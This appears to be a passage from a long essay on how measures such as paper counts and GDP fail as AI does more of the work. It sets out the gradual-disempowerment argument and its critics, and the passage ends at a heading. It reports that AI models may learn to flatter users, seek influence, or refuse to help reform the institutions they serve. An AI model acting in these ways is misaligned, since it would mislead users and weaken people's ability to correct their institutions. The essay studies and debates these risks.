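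### Rewarding fewer papers and more checking

The most direct way to discourage unnecessary papers is to stop paying for them. In 2020 the Chinese government told universities to end cash bonuses for publications. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which scientists drafted in 2012, asks institutions not to judge individuals by the impact factors of the journals they publish in. Universities and funders that joined a European agreement in 2022 have promised to rely mainly on expert judgement and to use numbers only to support it.

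Such promises don't solve the problem that led committees to count papers. Limiting how much each person may submit is more practical. Britain's 2021 national research assessment allowed at most five outputs per researcher. If our committee with 200 applicants asked for five papers each, it would have 1,000 to read instead of 4,000, and a sixth paper would no longer count. This weakens the incentive to salami slice more directly than arXiv's cap does, because it changes the reward rather than the speed of posting. Applicants could still benefit from reputation and citations, and from using AI to make their five papers look more impressive.

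Random checks can deter fraud even if few papers are checked, but only when the penalty for failing is large. Suppose publishing a fabricated paper is worth 1 to its author and a journal checks 5% of the papers it accepts. If the check always exposes the fraud and removes the benefit, the author still expects to gain unless getting caught also brings a penalty of at least 19. You and colleagues recommend random audits but want the results to serve as corrections rather than punishments. That is fair to people who made honest mistakes, but it would do little to stop paper mills if few papers are audited.

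Records of how the work was done would make papers harder to fake. Avasthi proposes that papers with raw data, code and a record of what AI did should move quickly, while those without should wait for a closer look. Honest researchers mostly have these records already. A paper mill would have to invent them and keep them consistent, although AI may make that easier too.

Rerunning an analysis is less demanding than replication, which requires new data. An AI system could download NHANES, repeat the calculation in a paper about depression and get the same numbers, even if the link it reports is one of the five in 100 that arose by chance. Only a fresh sample, or a record of every link the researchers tested, would expose the problem. AI can easily rerun the analyses in thousands of papers, but new clinical trials still need patients and new biology experiments still need a laboratory.

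Replication will therefore remain scarce in many sciences, so someone has to decide which results to replicate. Funders could pay for replications of the findings that other researchers rely on most, and universities could count that work toward promotion. Both would have to reward careful work regardless of the outcome, because replicators would have a reason to confirm the original findings if successful replications earned more than failed ones.

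## Growth as a target, and what GDP records when AI does the work

GDP is the nearest thing a country has to a single score because it covers nearly the whole economy. It has risen along with living standards partly because people did most of the work and bought most of the output. AI could reduce people's share of both and so weaken the link between GDP and living standards.

### What GDP counts

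Statisticians calculate GDP in two ways. The first adds up spending on finished products:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Investment here means making things that last, such as buildings, machines, software and research. Buying shares does not count. Imports are subtracted because the other items include spending on foreign goods.

The second method adds up the incomes that production generates: pay and benefits, profits, rent and interest, plus depreciation and some taxes. This total is gross domestic income (GDI). GDI should equal GDP, because whatever a buyer pays becomes somebody's income, but the two differ slightly because statisticians estimate them from different data.

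Sales of materials from one company to another do not add to GDP. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells the bread for $4. Total sales are $7, but only the $4 counts toward GDP, because the price of the bread already includes the cost of the flour and wheat.

GDP leaves out leisure, unpaid care, most environmental damage and how income is distributed. If two neighbours pay each other for childcare instead of looking after their own children, GDP rises although the children get no more care. The economist Simon Kuznets, who produced the first official estimates of American national income, warned the Senate in 1934 that a nation's welfare could hardly be inferred from them. He said the estimates showed neither how the income was distributed nor how hard people had worked for it.

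The best argument for GDP is that it correlates with many things it does not count. Charles Jones and Peter Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP?*, combined consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality into one measure of welfare. Across countries, its correlation with GDP per person was 0.98. GDP was less reliable for comparing two rich countries: France's GDP per person was about 67% of America's, but its welfare was about 92%. This evidence comes from economies in which people did the work and received much of the income, so we can't infer from it whether the correlation would hold in an economy where they no longer did.

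### When officials have to deliver growth

In China, an official's career can depend on GDP. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou studied 254 provincial leaders in 28 provinces from 1979 to 1995 for *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005). Leaders whose provinces grew faster were more likely to win promotion and less likely to lose their posts. Average growth over a leader's tenure mattered more than growth in any one year.

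Later studies dispute how much growth matters for the promotion of senior officials. A provincial leader with powerful friends may get both a promotion and generous state investment, which raises growth, so growth need not be the reason for the promotion. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu (2012) found that connections and education improved officials' rank in the Communist Party's Central Committee, but found no evidence that growth did. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan (2018) found that growth mattered more for promotion at lower levels of government. The incentive to pursue growth is probably real, but stronger for county officials than for provincial ones.

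Officials under this pressure can raise the reported figure without raising output. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then a provincial party chief and later China's premier, told the American ambassador that GDP figures were "man-made", according to a leaked diplomatic cable. He preferred to watch electricity use, rail freight and bank lending. These measures were useful because few careers depended on them, which is also why Braganza trusts replication rates.

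Luis Martinez made a similar check in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022). He compared changes in reported GDP with changes in night-time light for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. Satellites measure the light, so no statistical office can alter the readings. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. He estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by as much as 35%. At that rate, a country that grew by 4% a year would report 5.4%, and after ten years it would claim total growth of 69% instead of 48%.

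Growth in farming or services may add less light than growth in heavy industry, so a difference in light does not prove that anyone lied. Martinez found that the gap persisted after he accounted for many such differences between countries. It was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate, which is harder to explain by a country's mix of industries.

Researchers disagree even about whether China's official figures overstate or understate growth. Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin (2017) used night lights and concluded that the figures might understate it. Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song (2019) used tax data, among other evidence, and concluded that the figures had overstated growth by nearly two percentage points a year after 2008.

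An official can also raise GDP without false reporting, by building an airport that few people will use. National accounts value the airport at what it cost to build and record the investment as the work proceeds, before anyone knows how many passengers will come.

### How AI enters the accounts

A data centre enters GDP in the same way, but how the services it sells are counted depends on who buys them and what for. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that a personal ChatGPT subscription counts as consumption. When an AI company rents computing power to train a new model, the spending counts as investment because it is research. A foreign company's use of an American data centre counts as an export. But AI services that a car maker buys to run its factory are an intermediate input, like the baker's flour, and do not add to GDP directly.

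Suppose a car sells for $30,000, and its maker replaces $2,000 of office work per car with $500 of AI services from another company in the same country. If the price stays the same, the car still adds $30,000 to GDP. Wages fall by $2,000, the AI company's income rises by $500, and the car maker's profit rises by $1,500. GDP rises only if the change leads to more or better cars, or if the former office workers produce something else. AI can therefore replace people without changing GDP, only how the income is divided.

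An economy could consist entirely of machines producing for other machines. A mine might sell ore worth $10 billion to a chip maker, which sells chips worth $40 billion to a data-centre company. The data centre sells computing worth $30 billion, of which $5 billion goes to the mine and $25 billion to the chip maker. Total sales are $80 billion. The ore and the computing are intermediate inputs, so GDP is the $40 billion of chips. All of it is investment, and nobody has consumed anything. If the chips wear out within the year, all of GDP goes into replacing them.

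In the first quarter of 2025, investment in technology added more than one percentage point to the annual growth rate of the US economy. After Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted imported technology, the contribution was only about 0.3 points, because factories abroad make and assemble most of the hardware. Over the first nine months of the year, they attribute around 20% of GDP growth to technology investment net of imports. Consumer spending added far more, with 1.7 points in the second quarter and 2.4 in the third. Carpinelli and colleagues caution that official statistics may miss some AI investment, for example by classing servers as intermediate inputs.

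### GDP doubles while people consume less

The following invented economy lies between these two cases. It has no government or foreign trade, and its population and prices do not change.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 200 | +100% |
| Household consumption | 70 | 60 | −14% |
| Investment | 30 | 140 | +367% |
| Wages | 60 | 20 | −67% |
| Profits and other income | 40 | 180 | +350% |

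GDP doubles while household consumption falls by a seventh. If this took ten years, consumption would fall by 1.5% a year while GDP grew by 7.2% a year, a rate most governments would consider a great success.

The labour share drops from 60% to 10%. Households now earn 20 in wages and consume 60, so at least 40 of their consumption has to come from profits, savings or payments from other people, compared with at least 10 before the change. A household that owns no shares or property would depend on the generosity of those that do, which has political as well as economic consequences.

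*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) calls the gap between growth in output and growth in labour income "Ghost GDP". In its hypothetical economy, output rises by 100% and wages fall by 67%, so the gap is 167 percentage points. This figure overstates the loss to households, whose consumption falls by only 14%. The measure can also mislead if AI makes goods cheaper, because lower wages may then buy more, as the paper acknowledges.

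Lower consumption is not necessarily a bad sign, because a country that builds power stations and medical laboratories may consume less now in order to live better later. The invented economy would be worse for people only if its machines went on serving mainly other machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI operations could absorb almost all economic activity in this way while GDP keeps growing. Investment of 140 adds the same amount to GDP whether it goes toward better lives later or toward machines that mainly serve other machines.

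One objection to the invented economy is that investors ultimately expect to sell to consumers. If households have less to spend, new factories and data centres look less profitable, and investment should fall. The economy would be easier to sustain if the owners wanted more machines for their own sake, if governments were buying them for military competition, or if AI systems controlled a large share of spending.

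### Hardware that wears out and services that are free

Gross domestic product is "gross" because it doesn't subtract depreciation, the value that buildings and equipment lose through wear and obsolescence. Subtracting it gives net product. Suppose depreciation in the invented economy was 20 before the change and 120 afterwards, because most of the new investment was in chips that soon became obsolete. Net product would be 80 in both years, and the entire increase in GDP would have gone to replacing equipment.

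If the new machines lasted much longer, so depreciation rose only to 40, net product would double from 80 to 160, but households would still consume less than before. Net product corrects for equipment that wears out, but it does not show whether people benefit from the remaining output.

How quickly AI hardware loses value is uncertain. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a modern rack of AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including about $3 million for the rack itself. If the rack lasts three years, the owner has to set aside $1 million a year to replace it. If it lasts six, the owner has to set aside $500,000 a year. Renting out the whole rack at the prices they found would bring in $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, so it could pay for itself in about a year. The owner can also move older chips to less demanding work. Carpinelli and colleagues still expect data centres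 to add much less to net income than to gross income over the long run.

Free services cause an error in the other direction. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) report in *Making AI Count* that ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users in May 2025, of whom about 15.5 million paid for the standard subscription. The other 96% or so might have got useful help with their health or homework, but household consumption in the national accounts did not include it.

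GDP can also miss improvements in services. If a $20-a-month chatbot becomes twice as useful at the same price, statisticians should ideally record a fall in its quality-adjusted price and a rise in real output, but they have no agreed unit of usefulness. Coyle and Poquiz raise the same difficulty for songs that AI produces at almost no cost. It would be odd to value each one like a Taylor Swift song, but its production cost is little indication of what it is worth to listeners.

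GDP can therefore make an economy that keeps replacing its chips look better off than it is, and one that gives its people a free tutor look worse off. These errors don't necessarily cancel out, because they concern different things and may affect different people.

### Whether wages rise or collapse

Wages fall by two-thirds in the invented economy because the example says so. Economists have built models to work out when that would happen.

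Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks, some of which need far more computing than others. As technology improves, machines can do more of the tasks. The tasks depend on one another, so extra accounting is of little use without enough nursing or repair work. Workers are valuable while machines cannot do the tasks that limit total output. But workers displaced by machines crowd into the remaining tasks, and eventually workers are no longer scarce.

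Let *K* be the amount of capital per worker and *m* the fraction of tasks that machines can do. One unit of capital does as much as one worker on any of those tasks. With the settings Korinek and Suh use in their simulations:

Output per worker = 0.5 / (*m*²/*K* + (1 − *m*)²)

Wage = 0.5(1 − *m*)² / (*m*²/*K* + (1 − *m*)²)²

These formulas hold when *K* is at least *m*/(1 − *m*). With less capital, workers compete directly with machines. Output per worker is 0.5(*K* + 1), and the wage is 0.5, the same as the return on a unit of capital. The first row of the table shows the starting point.

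| Tasks machines can do | Capital per worker | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 4.6 | 2.14 | 1.40 | 66% |
| 70% | 4.6 | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 82% | 4.6 | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |
| 82% | 9.2 | 4.75 | 1.44 | 30% |
| 100% | 9.2 | 5.10 | 0.50 | 10% |

If capital stays the same, wages fall by nearly two-thirds once machines can do 82% of tasks, although people are still needed for the rest. Doubling capital restores the wage because the extra equipment makes the remaining human tasks scarce again. No amount of capital can restore it once machines can do every task.

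Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Suppose there are always harder tasks that machines cannot yet do. With the same settings, if the human share of tasks shrinks by 1% a year, wages grow by 2% a year in the long run. If it shrinks by 9% a year, they grow by 18%. Faster automation than that slows wage growth, which falls to 6% when the human share shrinks by 15% a year. Above 18%, wages collapse because investment can't keep up. The exact figures depend on the settings and are not forecasts.

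In one simulation, machines could do every task within 20 years. Wages rose slightly at first but collapsed before automation was complete, while output went on to grow by 18% a year. In another, a burst of automation left a long series of harder tasks not yet automated. Wages also collapsed, but started to recover after about nine years, once enough capital had built up.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Its conclusion seems more reassuring in that people can still earn a wage, because their work frees computing power for other uses. But a worker whose job would take $30,000 of computing a year to replicate cannot earn more than that, however rich the economy becomes. Output grows with computing power and wages do not, so the labour share of income goes to zero.

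Restrepo proves that in a competitive economy, total wages never fall below their level before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so they must earn at least that much in the economy that uses AI. Some workers could still lose heavily, because the proof covers only total wages.

Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing power, in which workers are the only scarce input. Actual workers already rely on machines and buildings, which they would have to rent for their zone. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers with no capital would produce 0.5 each, equal to the wage after full automation, so the model satisfies Restrepo's guarantee even though wages fall from 1.40 to 0.50. Restrepo acknowledges that the guarantee also weakens if AI companies bid up the price of land or energy, but he expects AI to help increase the supply of both.

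The main disagreement is about what workers need besides their own skills and how much it will cost them. Wages can keep rising if some valuable tasks always need people and investment keeps pace with automation. Korinek and Suh find that wages could also keep growing, even when machines could do all the work, if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. Scarce minerals or land would make the outlook for workers worse, because their owners would take a share of income that competition from extra machines could not reduce.

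### American growth and pay in 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate assumes the quarter's pace lasts a year, so output rose by about 1.1% in those three months. Investment, consumer spending and government spending all increased. Gross domestic income grew at an annual rate of 4.4%, and corporate profits rose by $206 billion.

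Employees received a record low share of US gross domestic income (GDI). International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of GDI in the third quarter. The United States is on course for its first full year with that share below half since records began in 1929.

Other series show a higher labour share because they measure it differently. The series Kulveit and colleagues cite, at around 60%, includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* covers only businesses outside farming. Comparing 60% from one series with 49.6% from another would wrongly suggest that the labour share had collapsed.

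Workers' pay can rise even as their share of income falls. If that share drops from 60% to 50% while output per worker rises by 30%, the average worker earns 8% more. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the decline in workers' share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, because the automation behind it also raised output. Their model assumes competitive markets, so it may not apply where the share fell because companies gained the power to charge more.

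These figures do not show that AI caused the record low. The shift from pay to profits started long before chatbots. Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, says that after-tax profits were 5.8% of GDP in 2000 and that this share has roughly doubled since. From 2019 to the second quarter of 2026, profits rose by 303% in computers and electronics, but also by 292% in chemicals, which includes drugs, and by 590% in fossil fuels. AI does not obviously explain the last two increases.

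If AI were already replacing many workers, output per hour should also be rising unusually fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that it rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, which is at the low end of the range for the past two years. This evidence is not conclusive, because companies may be spending on AI before they see much benefit from it.

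AI could also lower the labour share without replacing any workers. GDI includes depreciation, so buying chips that lose value quickly raises total income without adding to anyone's pay or profit. The investment boom also brings large profits to the companies that design chips and rent out computing. To separate these effects from replacement, researchers would need to compare similar industries or companies that adopted AI at different times to see whether the labour share fell further in those that adopted it first.

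### Measures to put beside GDP

The simplest measure to add would be the consumption of the household in the middle. Suppose the 70 consumed in the invented economy is split among five households as 6, 8, 10, 16 and 30. Later they consume 4, 5, 6, 10 and 35, a total of 60. Total consumption falls by 14%, but the middle household's falls by 40%. No other measure here shows as directly whether ordinary people share in growth. But surveys of spending are slow and miss some of what people get from public services. A government could also raise consumption for a while by neglecting its roads and power stations.

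Net product would reveal some of that neglect and show when a country is spending heavily just to replace its chips. Statistical offices already estimate it, so publishing it more prominently would take little extra work. But the estimates depend on guesses about how long equipment will last, and statisticians have little experience with AI hardware.

*GAGI* (2026) proposes adjusting GDP per person for inequality, which would help if AI income went to a few owners. But if everyone owned an equal share of the machines in the invented economy, inequality would be low and the index could double along with GDP even though everyone was consuming less.

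Putting a value on free services would correct an omission in GDP, but the methods give different results. Coyle and Poquiz list three: the cost of providing the service, the price of a paid version, and experiments that ask people how much money they would accept to give it up. The price of a paid version overstates what the service is worth to many free users, who have shown they won't pay it. The results of experiments depend on the question asked. TikTok users in the study by Bursztyn and colleagues valued their own accounts but would on average have paid to switch the platform off for everyone. A statistical office would record a benefit if it used the first answer and a loss if it used the second.

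A dashboard shows health, leisure, security, pollution and consumption separately instead of combining them into one number. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues for looking beyond output. People in two countries with much the same AI technology could live very differently, for example if one country used it to shorten working hours and the other to concentrate ownership. A dashboard would show the difference. But it does not determine how much pollution a government should accept in exchange for more leisure, and ministers can talk about whichever figure has improved.

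Official change has been slow. The new international standard for national accounts, approved in 2025, treats AI as a separate type of software and counts data as an asset. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Beyond GDP, with Diane Coyle on Two Think Minimum*, Coyle calls the revision very incremental and says she had hoped for more.

Any of these measures could be corrupted in turn if careers came to depend on it. A government that had to maximize median consumption could borrow money and hand it out before an election. It would gain less from doing this if it only had to explain itself whenever GDP rose and median consumption fell.

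## What happens when the measure no longer depends on people

A company judged only on profit still has to find workers and customers, so it can't neglect either group completely. A government judged only on growth still needs healthy, educated people to produce it. So even a crude measure can protect things it leaves out. If AI can do the work, much of that protection disappears. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about gradual disempowerment on this point. They think people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI system seizing power.

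### The argument premise by premise

Their argument has six premises:

1. People rely on large systems, such as economies and governments, that respond to human action and, on the whole, give people what they want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two things keep these systems responsive. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems need human work and thought to function.
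3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results can drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may produce those results more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

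AI can cause harm by following bad incentives more effectively, which is a familiar problem. For example, a model trained on users' approval may learn to flatter them, and a better measure would reduce the harm. AI can also cause harm by removing the need for people, even if the incentives stay the same. Suppose a mining company pays for a town's clinic because sick miners miss shifts. When machines replace the miners, the company closes the clinic. The company still pursues profit and hasn't found a new way to game that measure, but the clinic no longer contributes to it.

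Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on people is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society without it. For the same reason, there is no direct evidence of what would happen if it ended.

### What ties each system to people

Household spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and people can use their economic power by boycotting companies, striking or refusing to work in industries they dislike. AI would do the jobs that people refuse, and a strike has little force if the employer can rent replacements. Workers who lose their wages also have less power as customers. People may start to lose economic power before AI can do a particular job, because students have little reason to train for a profession they expect to vanish. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more attractive to employers.

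Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as ideas and customs competing to spread and survive. Some spread because they help people, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Until now they have all needed human carriers, which limited the harm, because a belief that ruins a community tends to disappear with it. If AI systems can also create, select and pass on ideas, a belief could keep spreading while its human followers suffer.

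Sydney was a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about them, so later models learned from those texts. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The episode did little harm, and it was mostly people who spread the persona, because they found it fascinating. This is evidence that AI can preserve a cultural pattern, but not that such a pattern can survive without a human audience.

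States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers and police officers come from the population and can refuse orders, which limits what a ruler can do to everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. These states need their citizens less, so they tend to be less responsive to them. But Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from citizens. Norway is a limited test, though, because it still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes.

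A small model, which is not in the paper, shows how economic dependence and voting can jointly affect public spending. A government chooses how much to spend on each citizen's health and schooling, *h*. It gets a benefit of 2(*s* + *v*)√*h*, where *s* is how much its income depends on citizens' work and *v* is how much the spending helps it win elections. If it cares only about this benefit minus the cost, it does best by spending *h* = (*s* + *v*)².

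| Situation | *s* | *v* | Spending per citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work and elections matter | 1 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| AI does the work and elections matter as much as before | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| AI does the work and elections matter little | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Spending falls by 89% when AI takes over the work, even though voters have as much power as before. The size of the fall depends on the chosen numbers, and the model leaves out two things that could soften it. Politicians may care about citizens for their own sake, and a government made rich by AI could easily afford to be generous. Voters could restore the original spending if elections mattered three times as much (*v* = 1.5). Whether people keep their influence therefore depends partly on whether they can strengthen deliberate control as the economy needs them less.

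### Losing influence and losing the means to live

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but decide less and less, and absolute disempowerment, in which they lose basic security or freedom.

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live comfortably on dividends or state payments, while most production serves AI operations | AI operations outbid people for land, energy and materials, so necessities become unaffordable |
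| Culture | Human art flourishes in a niche, while AI makes and selects most of what people see | People can't follow the culture around them, or it actively works against them |
| State | Services improve and elections continue, but politicians mostly enact what AI systems recommend | Citizens can neither understand the laws nor resist the government |

"Gradual Disempowerment" compares relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Indigenous artists there have better tools and reach wider audiences than their ancestors did, but their cultures are now marginal in the countries where they live.

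Relative disempowerment can turn into absolute disempowerment when supply is limited. Suppose people's incomes double while the economy grows twentyfold. Their share of total income drops to a tenth of what it was. They can buy twice as much of anything whose price has not changed, but if the price of land also rises twentyfold, they can afford only a tenth as much land. The danger is greatest for things that people need, that AI operations also use and that nobody can easily produce more of. A law that reserved enough farmland and energy for people would protect them from this danger even if their share of the economy kept shrinking.

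### When one system has to correct another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that social systems can influence each other through the same channels whether or not the influence helps people. People usually expect one system to correct another, as when governments regulate companies or public opinion restrains governments. But for decades, tobacco companies used their wealth to shape both public policy and attitudes to smoking.

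A remedy in one system can also make people more dependent on another. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then rely on payments from a government that no longer needed their taxes. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that many citizens might feel forced to become full-time activists, because their only way to get ahead would be to persuade the government to pay their group more.

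The same difficulty arises with culture. A government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what voters see. Giving voters more direct control of the government avoids that problem, but it leaves policy more exposed to whatever shapes public opinion.

None of this makes redistribution worse than leaving people without an income. But its design matters, because a payment that ministers can cut next year leaves citizens far more dependent on the government than owning shares in AI companies outright would.

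*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes that AI systems that select news to attract attention make visible crises seem more urgent than slow, serious problems. In this account, governments move money and staff to the crises and lose the experts who could plan ahead. They then delegate more decisions to AI, which makes that expertise even harder to rebuild. By the time the values built into the AI systems are out of date, nobody has the capacity to revise them.

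In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity to govern declines past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with some common safeguards. The theory is still a hypothesis because these figures don't come from the records of real governments. Researchers could test it by checking whether agencies lose prevention staff after a burst of media attention, whether those staff return, and whether agencies that lose more of them later delegate more to AI. They would also need to compare the results with earlier decades, since governments neglected prevention long before AI was used to select people's news. Sahoo recommends prevention budgets that only a supermajority can change, which may be worth having even if the rest of the theory is wrong.

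### Earlier versions by Christiano and Critch

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals whose results can be measured quickly, which adds to the advantage they already have over other goals. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was any good.

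Christiano imagined that this could lead companies to profit by manipulating their customers, and police forces to reduce complaints by suppressing them. Advisers would convince well-meaning investors that their money had done good. At first people would notice such failures and improve the measures. As the systems became too complicated to understand, people would have to delegate the repairs too, and judge those repairs by something measurable. This helps explain why correction might fail, which Kulveit and colleagues' account of lost dependence on people does not explain by itself.

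The second half of the essay describes a separate danger, that training might produce AI systems that want influence and perform well because it helps them get it. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require any AI system to have this motive.

Christiano explained in the comments on the essay that he was describing what happens if developers fail to build AI that tries to do what its users want. He thought they would probably succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues make the bolder claim that society could drift away from human interests even if every AI system did what its operator asked. Most of their critics object to this claim.

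*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, focuses on competition. In its story, companies adopt software that manages their staff. The most automated companies negotiate faster, and the rest have to copy them or fall behind. Automated companies in construction, materials and other industries begin to trade mainly with one another, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to stop them under competition law, which is based on harm to consumers. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are dangerous, people depend on them too much to shut them down. Industry eventually uses up or destroys things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water.

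Critch then changed the details, but the story ended the same way. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate instead of being bypassed. He compared this to friends walking to a restaurant, who will get there even if one wanders off or someone else takes the lead. If he is right, making one company's AI safe will not be enough, and people also need to reduce the competitive pressure on all companies. But every version assumes that this pressure never lets up, so the shared ending is not independent evidence that the pressure will last.

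### Would people see it coming and stop it?

Opinions differ widely on how likely this is. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats it as the default outcome even if developers solve alignment, meaning they can make AI do what they and its users intend. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

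Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is also doubtful. In the online discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, he argued that people with capable and loyal AI would ask it whether a plan would leave them powerless, and would reject the plan if the AI said it would. Self-interest would be enough to make them do this, because shareholders, directors and politicians all want to keep their own power. He was more worried that some people would use AI to take power from others.

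One co-author replied that people may knowingly walk into a trap if avoiding it means giving up too much. Every company might prefer to keep people in charge of important decisions, but a company that waits for human approval could lose business to one that doesn't. Another participant in the discussion said that a treaty to prevent such a race works only if nearly everyone joins, so the race would continue if half the decision-makers ignored their AI's advice to join.

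Deezer and Facebook both noticed a problem with what their services promoted. Deezer gave up very little when it stopped recommending AI music, but Facebook would not extend its remedy for outrage if that meant significantly fewer interactions. This fits the co-author's view that how much one gives up by holding back matters more than foresight, though two cases can't establish a rule.

Critics of Kulveit and colleagues also dispute who would be making the decisions. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a few states and companies lead in AI, that they deal with one another repeatedly, and that honest AI could help them reach agreements. In the discussion of the paper, a co-author answered that even presidents and chief executives have less freedom than they seem to, because they partly serve the institutions they lead. The co-author added that an AI system built to serve an institution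 might refuse to help anyone reform it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that people don't always lose out when they hand decisions to AI. Well-aligned AI could be better informed and less selfish than the officials it replaces. On this view, the important thing to protect is people's ability to change course, just as a patient who follows a good doctor's advice is still in control as long as they can find another doctor.

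If the process is slow, people might have plenty of time to change course after it begins, when they would understand the problem better. Christiano doubted that this would work if people delegated on a very large scale. In 2021 he told the podcast AXRP that once people had handed their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they would have no alternative workforce, and almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AI systems, would oppose going back. Waiting is therefore safe only if clear warning signs appear before people depend on AI that completely.

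### The search for a mechanism

In a later exchange with Raymond Douglas, another co-author, Greenblatt said he could not come up with a coherent account of gradual disempowerment that matched the paper's claims. Douglas had recommended AI that makes people more useful instead of replacing them. Greenblatt thought this would achieve little, since full automation would probably follow soon anyway. Douglas replied that the period in which people and AI together outperform AI alone is especially valuable, so extending it would help.

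*The Intelligence Curse*, a set of essays on the same danger, agrees with Douglas. It argues that good institutions will not be stable once people lose their economic relevance, so society should also spread technology that keeps people relevant. Greenblatt prefers more targeted measures, and in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* he doubts that human labour losing its value would lead to huge numbers of deaths.

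Douglas thinks some readers misunderstood the paper as an argument about competition alone. Society already contains organisations and movements that may try to expand even without a rival. Technology can also make people harm themselves when it gives nobody a competitive advantage, as some drugs do by strengthening one urge at the expense of the rest. A world government could end competition between countries without solving these problems. If Douglas is right, Critch's remedy of reducing competitive pressure would not be enough. But broadening the argument also makes it harder to say what would count as evidence against it.

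*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, written by a critic, tries to supply a concrete mechanism. In its scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and AI is slightly misaligned but does not seek power. People who use AI freely get ahead of those who are careful. The free users come to believe whatever justifies their choice, for example that AI deserves a share of resources for its own projects, and they prefer products that don't warn them about the long run. Careful people become a shrinking minority. The critic found this scenario more convincing than expected.

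The scenario requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for years, which may be unlikely. The researcher Carl Shulman raised this objection in a comment on Christiano's essay. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it straight away to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as the manipulation of users for clicks. If AI were too badly aligned for that, he thought people would lose control almost completely. Either way, society would not spend long in the intermediate state that the scenario describes.

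Institutions may also slow this process. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that how quickly AI has effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. If so, people will have more time to notice problems and fix them. But a slow change can still end badly, and some organisations can remain slow for longer than others. An insurer that insists on human decisions may lose customers to a cheaper competitor, while a court can keep human judges without losing cases to a rival.

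### Can owners, audiences and courts still say no?

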